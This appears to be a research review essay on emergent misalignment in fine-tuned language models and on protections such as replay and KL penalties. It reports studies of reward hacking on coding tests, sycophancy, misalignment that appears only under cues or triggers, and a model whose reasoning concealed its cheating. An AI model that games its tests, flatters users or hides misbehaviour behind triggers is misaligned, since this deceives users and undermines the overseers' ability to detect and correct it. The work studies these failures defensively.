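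| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The amount of replay made little difference to GPT-4o. Even when only a tenth of the examples were ordinary chat, its answers to ordinary questions showed no apparent misalignment. Raising the share of ordinary chat to four fifths reduced the rate of cued misalignment only from 25.0% to 22.3%. The toy model behaves similarly, since it reaches the same end point for any positive weight on the outside prompts. Some cued misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code.

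The rates on individual questions were less regular. When GPT-4o was asked for one wish, misalignment under the cue peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. Reducing the share of insecure code therefore doesn't guarantee fewer misaligned answers to every question.

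Even so, replay helps when cues are present, as Dubiński's team emphasize. In the original experiments, without replay, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. With replay, the rates are below 0.4% without cues and about 22% to 25% with them. The comparison is loose because the prompts and cues were not identical, but it suggests that replay cut the cued rate by more than half. The cued rate also went from about 3 times the ordinary rate to more than 50 times, so the ordinary rate became a far worse guide to the cued one.

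A cue didn't have to match the training data exactly. In GPT-4o, code templates and the outline of a web application also raised the rate, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less. Such cues would be common in prompts to a coding assistant. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which could appear in a question on almost any subject.

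*ContextLift* (2026) reports similar figures after diluting harmful data with benign data. Without cues, 1.7% to 2.4% of answers were misaligned. A cue from the harmful data's subject raised the rate to 11.5%, 16.9% and 22.0% in three comparisons. Adding a further 20% of general safety examples lowered these rates to 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3%, a reduction of about a sixth to a third. Duplicating safety examples didn't help.

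*ContextLift* proposes placing the safety examples in contexts taken from the fine-tuning data. Models trained this way largely stopped giving bad advice when the context merely resembled the training data. They still gave misaligned answers to 93% to 99% of held-out prompts from the harmful domain, almost exactly as often as models trained with general safety data. The network could evidently learn both behaviors, so general replay probably fails on cued prompts because it doesn't cover them. Some misalignment remained on prompts whose cue implied a request in the harmful domain, where it is hard to say which behavior the training called for.

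### Good and bad answers to the same prompts

If good and bad answers follow the same kind of prompt, the model can't separate them by context. Wang and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o by varying the share of bad answers among 6,000 examples. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and another mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. On their 44 test questions, misalignment first appeared at 75% bad answers for code and 25% for health.

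Here, as in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's mixture, the model does best by giving bad answers about as often as they occur in the data. This dilution weakens what the model learns both on the task and elsewhere. That helps someone worried about a few bad examples in a large dataset, but it would also weaken the new behavior for a developer who wants it.

The 25% and 75% thresholds probably don't compare health and code fairly. Ten of the 44 test questions are about health, so a model trained on bad health advice was tested partly on its own training subject, while none of the listed question categories is about programming. A coding cue could have revealed misalignment in the code models at a lower share of bad answers.

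Measurements inside the model also suggest that a model with no misaligned answers on the test questions may still have changed. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into many separate features. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The feature became substantially more active once 5% of the examples were bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero.

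### Ordinary chat after the damage

A developer can also fine-tune on the new data first, then try to restore the model by training it on ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the Python-string prompt, ten times the rate without it. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, so these rates amount to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 with the prompt and one without it.

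The original model gave none under the same prompt, so a trace of the damage seems to remain. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, as did models restored with chat from a different public dataset. In DeepSeek-V3.1 it persisted even after about 43,000 chat examples. But a rate of 0.41% is better evidence that long training on ordinary chat removes nearly all of the misalignment, including most of what a coding cue would bring out, than that a bad character remains hidden.

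The order of training appears to matter a lot. If the insecure code was the usual 6,000 examples, mixing in 10,000 chat examples would make a dataset that is 38% code. GPT-4o's cued rates were 22.3% and 25.0% after training on mixtures with 20% and 90% code, so the rate for a 38% mixture would probably fall between them. Either rate is more than fifty times the rate after training on the same kinds of data in sequence. Training on a mixture reinforces insecure code until the end, while the last stage of sequential training uses only chat examples. The later chat probably also weakens the task, which would matter to a developer whose task was useful.

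Wang and colleagues found that the choice of repair data affects how much of the task behavior remains. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. After the repair, however, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while data from the same subject reverses more of the original training. The number of examples a repair needs is less certain, because Rao and colleagues traced much of a similarly rapid recovery to differences in answer length.

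### Compartments without replay

The contrast between harmful and replayed examples may teach the model to separate them. An earlier dataset from Betley and colleagues seemed to support this explanation. It contained 90 questions with harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples that the model itself had answered. After training on the mixture, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT. With the formatting instruction but no system prompt, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

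*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tested that explanation by leaving out the benign data. Every training example gave harmful advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The study then asked the eight standard questions with and without the instruction:

| Model | Medicine, without / with | Finance, without / with | Sports, without / with |
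|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.3% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 1.3% / 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.3% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.3% |

When the medical data had no tags, the models gave misaligned answers to 9.5–23.5% of ordinary questions. With tags, almost all of that misalignment disappeared from ordinary questions but returned when the instruction was present. Mixing in benign medical advice without tags hardly changed either figure. A constant cue in the harmful data was enough to produce compartments, so replay can't be their only cause.

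However, all three models were chat models whose earlier training had already taught them to behave well on prompts without tags, so fine-tuning only had to change what they did when the tags appeared. The result therefore doesn't show that models form compartments without ever seeing good behavior. The study also used only LoRA, so it doesn't show whether training all the weights would have the same effect.

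Containment was much weaker for financial advice. According to the study, harmful financial advice is harder to isolate because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge. Another possible reason is that one of the standard questions is about making a quick buck, which is close to the training subject.

The cue also worked when the wording changed. In Qwen, two rephrasings of the instruction about tags gave bad answers at rates of 11.2% and 10.0%, compared with 21.8% for the original. In another run, the training prompts told the model to begin its answer with a phrase about something looking like a duck. That phrase gave a rate of 17.5%, and one about quacking gave 23.8%. These rates are consistent with 14 and 19 bad answers out of 80, so the difference is probably noise. A developer can't rule out a cue by testing one exact phrase, and a filter for that phrase wouldn't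 remove the behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment largely confined to certain prompts in models trained without replay. In one dataset, the assistant writes insecure code that the user has requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. GPT-4.1, trained on these examples alone, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a remark about preparing class materials to the questions, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

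They found stranger cues when they tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains with a system prompt that explains the bad behavior, then removes it. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, the resulting models mostly stopped calling themselves Hitler. With the training instruction, they called themselves Hitler almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behavior back, at substantial rates that varied widely between training runs. A developer who tried to list every relevant cue in advance would probably not have thought of the opposite instruction.

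Misalignment may also depend on how far the bad answers depart from the model's own style. Dubiński's team used a system prompt that called for wrong answers and trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers written by either GPT-4.1 itself or a Qwen model. With the same prompt on the standard questions, the misalignment rate was 11.6% after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With other system prompts, including an opposite one, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. *RL's Razor* similarly found that training answers closer to the original model's outputs cause less forgetting. However, training on a model's own answers isn't a reliable defense, since the same change did not help a Qwen model.

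These results suggest that the problem lies with the cues in the task data rather than with replay. Training on insecure code already produced more misalignment under coding cues before anyone added replay. Replay then removed most of the misalignment that appeared without cues, which had been the developer's easiest warning that something was wrong.

### Evidence from production-like training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar split in a far more realistic setting. They studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, in Anthropic's own reinforcement-learning environments. On coding tasks, the models could end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or make every comparison count as equal. Models that learned such tricks also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated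 tests.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment on chat-like tests fell to zero, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. That is the worst case among several tests, but it is much more than remained after the chat training in the insecure-code experiment. Agentic work probably resembles chat less than a standard question with a Python template does, so the correction was less likely to carry over. The two experiments also differ in their models and training methods, so it is hard to isolate the cause.

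This safety training resembles replay but doesn't test it exactly, because it rewarded good answers instead of copying the original model's. Both have the same coverage problem. A developer who takes the examples meant to preserve behavior only from chat has no direct evidence about how the model behaves when it runs code or handles files.

Golechha, Black and Bloom later tried to reproduce the first half of the finding at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained open models with the same kinds of exploitable coding tasks. Most models learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave misaligned answers 4.4% of the time on Betley's questions and 71% of the time on a test in which it could frame a colleague. Large gaps between kinds of test can evidently appear without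 any later safety training on chat. Such gaps don't explain away Anthropic's result, because the 70% compares performance on agentic tests before and after the safety training.

Golechha and colleagues also found a side effect of applying a KL penalty on task inputs, which in this case were coding prompts. With the penalty, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model discussed the trick more openly in its reasoning and was more misaligned on other tests. One possible reason is that reasoning makes up much of the output, so the model can keep the penalty low by reasoning as before and changing only the few lines of code that do the cheating. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorized the trick. Either way, a developer checking on the model by reading its reasoning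 would learn less with the penalty.

### What carries over to harmless data

All these experiments used training data that taught bad behavior, such as poisonous recipes, insecure code and cheating. Most developers fine-tune on harmless data. None of the experiments used replay while training on such data and then tested the model's character with cues from it, so it would be a mistake to apply the 22% figure to a model trained on ordinary customer support. Other work, however, shows that harmless behaviors can also depend on context.

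*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes models that learned pairs of harmless traits, such as answering in French and being playful. In some runs, every training prompt began with the same irrelevant text. When the researchers tested these models without any opening text, both traits disappeared. Using thousands of different wordings of a relevant opening, instead of one fixed wording, restored most of the French. But in another experiment, where the traits were answering in Spanish and writing in capital letters, irrelevant system prompts made the traits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run, so it seems safest to conclude that a constant phrase can confine a harmless trait but doesn't always.

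Commercial models show similar habits after full-scale training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search program that combines prompt features, such as a restricted answer format or technical vocabulary, and favors combinations that produce a given failure. When a user asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Opus 4.5 treated a worried parent's message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. The second case is closer to character, because the model gave a puzzle solution to someone who needed help.

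In the search for unwarranted contradictions, 52% of the 75 final results for Haiku 4.5 were real failures, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. The program selects for prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't indicate how often ordinary users would see them. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the most effective prompts, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the answers on average, so the failures weren't just due to the exact wording.

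Murray and colleagues attribute such habits to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each with its own style and purpose. For example, a set of coding examples with unusually formal prompts may teach a model that formal language calls for code. For commercial models this remains an inference, because the training data is private. But they could trace failures to particular data in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training examples. In such training, each chunk dilutes the others, much as replay would, yet models still learn accidental associations.

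A trait can also spread beyond the context it was trained in when the model is one that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality users could select in ChatGPT, but that also happened to favor answers with such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as elsewhere.

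OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The absolute rate was much lower without it, so the trait was strongly tied to the prompt but also spread beyond it. This is the opposite risk from the one in the fish experiment. Testers who used only the Nerdy prompt would have missed the spread, although in practice users noticed it.

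Replaying a model's own answers preserves any quirks they contain, so the answers should come from a version of the model that doesn't yet have the unwanted trait. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never had it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its supervised training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model picks up a habit from a reward, writes answers that show it, and then trains on those answers.

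## Penalties computed on prompts outside the task

Developers can average the KL penalty over any set of prompts $S$. If $S$ contains no task inputs, the penalty applies only where the developer wants to keep the original model's answers, so it doesn't directly oppose training on the labels. In the toy model with two weights, a penalty on prompts outside the task kept the whole task effect and removed the change elsewhere, while a penalty on task inputs shrank both by the same factor. Several experiments with real models have come close to that result, though the protection was usually incomplete.

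### Earlier forms of the idea

The early work concerned lost skills rather than character. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal for small neural networks whose old training data was no longer available. Before training a network on a new task, Robins fed it random inputs unrelated to that task and recorded its outputs. He then mixed these pairs into the new training data, with the recorded outputs as targets.

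Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, put the penalty on the new task's inputs instead. Their image classifiers had a separate output layer for each task. To teach a scene classifier to recognize bird species, for example, they first ran every bird photograph through the original network and recorded the probability it gave each type of scene. They then trained the network on the birds while penalizing changes in those probabilities. To give small probabilities more weight, they took square roots and rescaled, so 90% and 10% became 75% and 25%. Because the two tasks had separate outputs, the penalty did not contradict the new labels, as it can in a chat model.

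Their results imply these losses of accuracy on the old task, in percentage points:

| Old task | New task | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty on new images | Old images mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty prevented more than half of the loss when the new images were photographs, but only about a quarter when they were handwritten digits. Mixing in the old images prevented nearly all of the loss from digits, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. The penalty did worse because the digits were unsuitable inputs for computing it. Li and Hoiem had expected this, since digits look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet.

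Li and Hoiem also mention a similar, independently developed method whose creators concluded that the old data is necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks, because they started with large datasets and added small ones, while the other group did the reverse. Fine-tuning a chat model resembles Li and Hoiem's more favorable case.

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) later found that the penalty helped a classifier learn a new task when it was closely related to the old one, but could prevent it from learning the new task well when the two were very different, as with flowers followed by cars. The paper estimated how related two tasks were by training a small network to compress and rebuild the old task's images, then checking how well it rebuilt the new ones. The penalty still reduced forgetting when a network learned scenes, birds and flowers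 in turn. Accuracy on scenes fell from about 64% to 61.2% with the penalty and to 46.0% without it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) compared mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training with strengthening the KL penalty on the task prompts. Raising the penalty's weight reduced reward substantially and never fully reversed the model's losses on two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing in pretraining text, at the right weight, reversed the losses on both tests and reduced reward only slightly.

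That comparison favors outside data, but the added term trained the model on real documents instead of holding it to its earlier outputs, so it may have retaught some skills. The comparison is also weak evidence about character. Mixing in the documents hardly changed how people rated the answers, and the smallest model trained this way was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The KL penalty worked better for Qwen. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that, with Qwen's reward model, the penalty was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks outside code and mathematics.

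### A penalty on a separate alignment set

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied character most directly, in *Selective Generalization* (July 2025). They wanted a model to learn its task fully without picking up bad behavior on other subjects. Besides the task data $D$, they used an alignment set $A$ with less than a quarter as many examples. By design, $A$ did not cover all the contexts in which the bad behavior would appear.

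Their KL method is the usual reverse-KL penalty with $S=A$, so it needs only the prompts in $A$. Weighted replay applies the replay loss to $A$ and also uses the answers. They also tried plain mixing, which adds $A$ to the training data without extra weight, and five more elaborate methods. One added a penalty for changes in the model's internal activations on $A$. Another, gradient projection, removed from each task gradient its component along the gradient on $A$. The others were direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad answers, and two variants of LoRA.

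In the first experiment, Azarbal's team trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to make it misbehave only on medical questions. This goal is artificial, but it cleanly tests whether a method can separate the task from everything else. The alignment set held about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and since the original model never scored below 80, the team counted anything below 80 as misaligned. The usual cutoff is 30, so their rates aren't comparable with other studies'.

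For each method, they varied the strength and plotted the rate of bad medical advice against the rate of aligned answers to general questions. Every method showed a tradeoff. Plain mixing made general alignment slightly worse. Giving the replayed examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and preference optimization gave the best combinations of task learning and general alignment, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the tradeoff further. Results varied little between runs. Another group using the same medical data also found that the KL penalty worked better than mixing.

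The second experiment is closer to what could happen to an honest developer. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model, with about 2 billion parameters, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer. In others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the assistant to confirm it. The assistant therefore said yes to every request for confirmation, although none of the data was flattery.

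The model became better at these problems and at modular arithmetic, which the data didn't include. It also became sycophantic, more often confirming users' false claims even when it answered correctly if asked directly. The effect was strongest in mathematics, but it also appeared in questions about medicine and capital cities.

This time the alignment set contained conversations where the assistant corrected a user who had named the wrong capital. The KL penalty and the penalty on internal activations both looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to flattery. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide, with six random seeds per method. In both experiments, a careful reader could also have spotted the bias in the data in advance.

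None of the seven methods put the KL penalty on task inputs, so the study compares ways of using outside prompts and can't show that outside prompts are better than task prompts.

### Why the penalty beat replay

A KL penalty and replay on the same prompts should give similar results if the original model wrote the replayed answers, because the replay loss is then forward KL plus a constant. A commenter on the post raised this point, and the reply was that the answers in the first experiment came from a human preference dataset, not from the model. Some of the "good" answers in that dataset were good only compared with the bad ones they were paired with.

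This confounds the comparison. If the answers come from some other source $R$, the replay term for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(R\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)+H(R),$$

where the entropy $H(R)$ is fixed. Its minimum is at $R$, not at the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question about a family quarrel well, but would have written the dataset's answer with a probability of only one in a million. The replay loss for that example starts at 13.8, and training can lower it only by changing an answer that was fine. The KL penalty for the same prompt starts at zero, and so does its gradient. It begins to act only when the task data has moved the model. Replay on foreign answers is thus a second round of fine-tuning, which may be why it slightly lowered general alignment.

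In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the replayed text and the form of the loss separately, though they measured knowledge rather than character. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. One set of replayed text came from the training corpus of another model, OLMo 3. Llama generated the other set from only the marker that opens a text, producing passages such as a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. This is pseudo-rehearsal again, except that the model also generates the inputs.

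With forward KL on either set, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary replay of the OLMo text made forgetting worse than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the replay loss forces the model to learn a new body of text, while the KL penalty only penalizes changes in its predictions.

On text the model generated, the only difference between replay and the KL penalty is that replay is noisier, because it treats each sampled token as the only correct one, while the penalty uses the probabilities of all possible tokens. In a smaller model fine-tuned on mathematical text, replay did only slightly worse than the penalty.

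An experiment on behavior gives the same picture. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to show a behavior under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and tried to keep it from appearing under other system prompts. The behavior was either mentioning goblins or cheating on programming tests. They compared forward KL on prompts with no system prompt against replay of the original model's own answers to such prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate under the training prompt and the second is the average under other system prompts:

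| Model and behavior | No protection | KL penalty | Replay of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

Replay did about as well as the penalty everywhere. So the advantage that Azarbal's team found probably came mostly from the source of the answers, and a developer who replays the model's own answers can expect about as much protection as the penalty would give. The KL penalty still has one practical advantage. It needs only prompts, so mediocre answers in a dataset don't affect it as long as the prompts are useful.

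When Kaczér and colleagues tried replay, mixing in answers from a public dataset tended to make their models incoherent more often, so they added a variant in which the original model answered the same prompts. *GR-SAP* (2026) applies the same principle to safety training. Companies rarely publish the data they use to train models to refuse harmful requests, so the method generates similar questions, has the model answer them, and mixes the pairs into the fine-tuning data.

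### Compared with a penalty on the task

In the table from Zhao and colleagues, the trained behavior stayed as strong as before or became stronger, while it fell by 72% to 89% under other system prompts. A penalty on task inputs usually can't do both. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a task penalty strong enough to nearly eliminate general misalignment also weakened the trained behavior, though the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

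Zhao and colleagues made a direct comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader accepted any function that ran without an error, so an empty test earned full marks. During training, the system prompt described the model as a programmer. One version had the usual KL penalty under that prompt. Another had reverse KL computed without the system prompt, and both penalties had a weight of 0.05. Zhao's team then tested the models under four system prompts, including one that forbade cheating. Here are the average accuracy over the four and the range of cheating rates:

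| Training | Accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| KL under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL without the system prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the second kept the gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters when the penalty's size is fixed. It isn't conclusive, because the penalized models' accuracy under a single prompt varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points, and a weaker penalty under the training prompt might have kept more of the gain.

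Surprisingly, cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where the second penalty didn't apply. In the supervised experiments, the unwanted behavior stayed strong under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the model learns. Supervised examples show the model the behavior repeatedly, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find the trick by chance before the reward can strengthen it. A penalty that makes the trick less likely in general may keep the model from finding it. If so, the result depends on cheating being rare at the start, and the same penalty might be less effective on a model that already knows the trick.

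These tests changed the system prompt but measured the same behavior. A model that no longer cheats on programming tests under a different system prompt may still have become less honest about other things. Of the experiments here, only those by Azarbal's team tested whether a penalty computed on prompts outside the task protects character on other subjects.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses both kinds of prompt to repair a model that has lost its refusals in fine-tuning. On harmful requests, the target is the original model's distribution over answers. On task prompts, the target is the damaged model's distribution, because that model has the skill the developer wants to keep. A penalty toward the original model on all prompts would erase part of that skill. However, using separate targets requires the developer to label each prompt in advance as harmful or task-related,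 and a request that mixes the two has no obvious label.

### Room to learn, and what happens afterwards

The toy model is built with room for the new behavior. Marek and colleagues used very small models to test when real networks have such room. They pretrained two models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated. The model pretrained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

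Other runs gave the same result. Models that were small or had been trained for very long failed to reach the target on the new text under a strong penalty, and forgot a great deal when a weak one let them reach it. This matters because developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Even so, the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned Verilog with almost no forgetting. Keeping a chat model's manner probably takes much less capacity than storing a second language, so limited capacity seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to preserving character, though nobody in these studies measured this.

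The penalty also let Marek and colleagues train faster. High learning rates normally cause more forgetting, and low ones need many more steps to reach the same result. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and still cause little forgetting.

According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that KL regularization suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment generalizes again after minimal training without the regularization.

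The toy model suggests how this could happen. With $s=3$ and a penalty elsewhere, training ends at $a=0$ and $b=1$. Suppose the developer then drops the penalty and continues training on data that pushes the task output from 1 to 2. Gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.3 and $b$ by 0.1, so the output elsewhere rises from 0 to 0.9. The earlier penalty kept the shared weight $a$ at zero but did not make it harder to change. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would therefore have to apply a penalty in each later run as well as in its own training.

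### How far the protection reaches

A penalty on prompts outside the task still directly constrains the model only on the prompts it includes, and the density-ratio bound applies to it as it does to a penalty on task inputs. Whether it protects the model's character on other prompts depends on how the model generalizes.

In Azarbal and colleagues' divisor experiment, alignment examples about divisors prevented sycophancy on divisor problems, but examples from more distant subjects did not. They described the pattern as partly anecdotal, but judged that similarity in meaning between the alignment data and the test questions helped predict whether a method would work. In the medical experiment, mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples worked better than using the original set, which had only about 200 distinct examples.

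To study this in a cleaner setting, they taught the small Gemma model an artificial rule. Each prompt contained a point in a square and a trigger word, and the model had to name a color. The trigger words came from seven categories of 15 words each: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. For most categories, the answer was orange or green, depending on where the point lay. Random strings followed a different rule, and their answers were green or blue. After training on 12 words per category, the model answered perfectly, even for words and points it had not seen.

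They then changed the rule for positive emotions only and fine-tuned the model on nine words from that category. The model learned the new rule but applied it to every category, so its accuracy on all the others fell from 100% to zero. Emergent misalignment involves the same kind of spread, but only partially.

The next experiment added a single word from another category, with 20 points and the original colors. The model got that word right and kept the new rule for positive emotions, but it mostly stayed wrong on other words, including others from the added word's category. If the added word was "pizza", for example, the model learned an exception for "pizza" rather than that foods kept their old colors. With random strings, however, adding one restored much of the accuracy on the others.

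Adding five words from one category recovered more of that category, and for objects, foods, actions and animals it also improved categories with no added examples. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Their accuracy rose slowly even with more words, and the gains rarely spread to other categories.

The original model had answered every prompt correctly, so the added examples matched what it would have answered itself. The failures therefore can't be explained by answers that differed from the model's own, and a KL penalty on the same prompts would have had nearly the same target. The model failed because memorizing a few exceptions was easier than restricting the new rule to positive emotions.

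Azarbal and colleagues attribute the differences between categories to distance in meaning. Sad words are close to happy ones, so the model has trouble separating them, while random strings are far from both. This explanation seems plausible for negative emotions but less convincing for random strings, which also had their own color rule from the start. That rule may have made them easier to separate regardless of meaning. If distance does matter, the prompts closest to the task are the hardest to protect and the least likely to benefit from protection applied elsewhere.

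Zhao and colleagues found a much wider effect. They computed their penalty only on prompts without a system prompt, yet it reduced the trained behavior under many different system prompts. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior in every context, so preserving that persona also preserves much of the model's behavior elsewhere. To test this, they trained 120 models across four behaviors and 15 system prompts. They measured how far each system prompt moved the original model's internal activations from their default position. The further a prompt moved them, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

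They then deliberately changed the distance. They first trained a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a playful mentor prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat under the same prompt. Cheating was 18.5 points more common under the mentor prompt than under others without the first step, but the gap vanished when that step was included. Training the model to imitate three other characters under the mentor prompt also narrowed the gap, to between 7 and 12 points, but in those cases the mentor prompt had also moved closer to the default. These results fit the account, which would explain why a penalty on plain prompts can also protect behavior on prompts it wasn't computed on.

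A penalty computed on plain prompts does not necessarily protect every context. Under other system prompts, the penalized Llama model still cheated about a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues also note that they tested only system prompts, while a context can also build up over a long conversation or come from a document or the way a user frames a request. The coding templates that brought out conditional misalignment after replay are examples of such contexts.

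Zhao's team also trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. For all four types of trigger, the penalty reduced misbehavior when the trigger was absent but barely changed it when the trigger was present. This is useful to a developer who wants to confine a behavior to one context. But if the behavior is harmful and the trigger is unknown, the penalty makes the problem harder to notice, as replay can.

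## Choosing the probe prompts

No set of probes (prompts from outside the task, used to compute a penalty or run a test) covers everything users might type. Two studies from the summer of 2026 found that fine-tuning damages a model's character unevenly, so some probes may miss the damage. They also found that the original model's activations partly predict where it will occur.

### Distance from the training data

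In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chat models. They kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when a system prompt told it to be evil. This removed prompts such as requests to translate a sentence, which give a model little opportunity to show bad character.

They then ran each original model on the training prompts, recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them to get a center $\mu$. The distance from the training data to a new prompt with activations $h(x)$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

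$$d(x)=1-\frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

Six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned, in twelve combinations, on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The fine-tuned models answered the 822 prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). In all twelve settings, prompts closer to the training data got worse answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. The correlation was −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the pattern came from fine-tuning.

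These correlations compare averages over groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, split them into groups of up to 20, and used each group's mean score, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If distance explained only 5% of that variation, groups of 20 would still give a correlation of about

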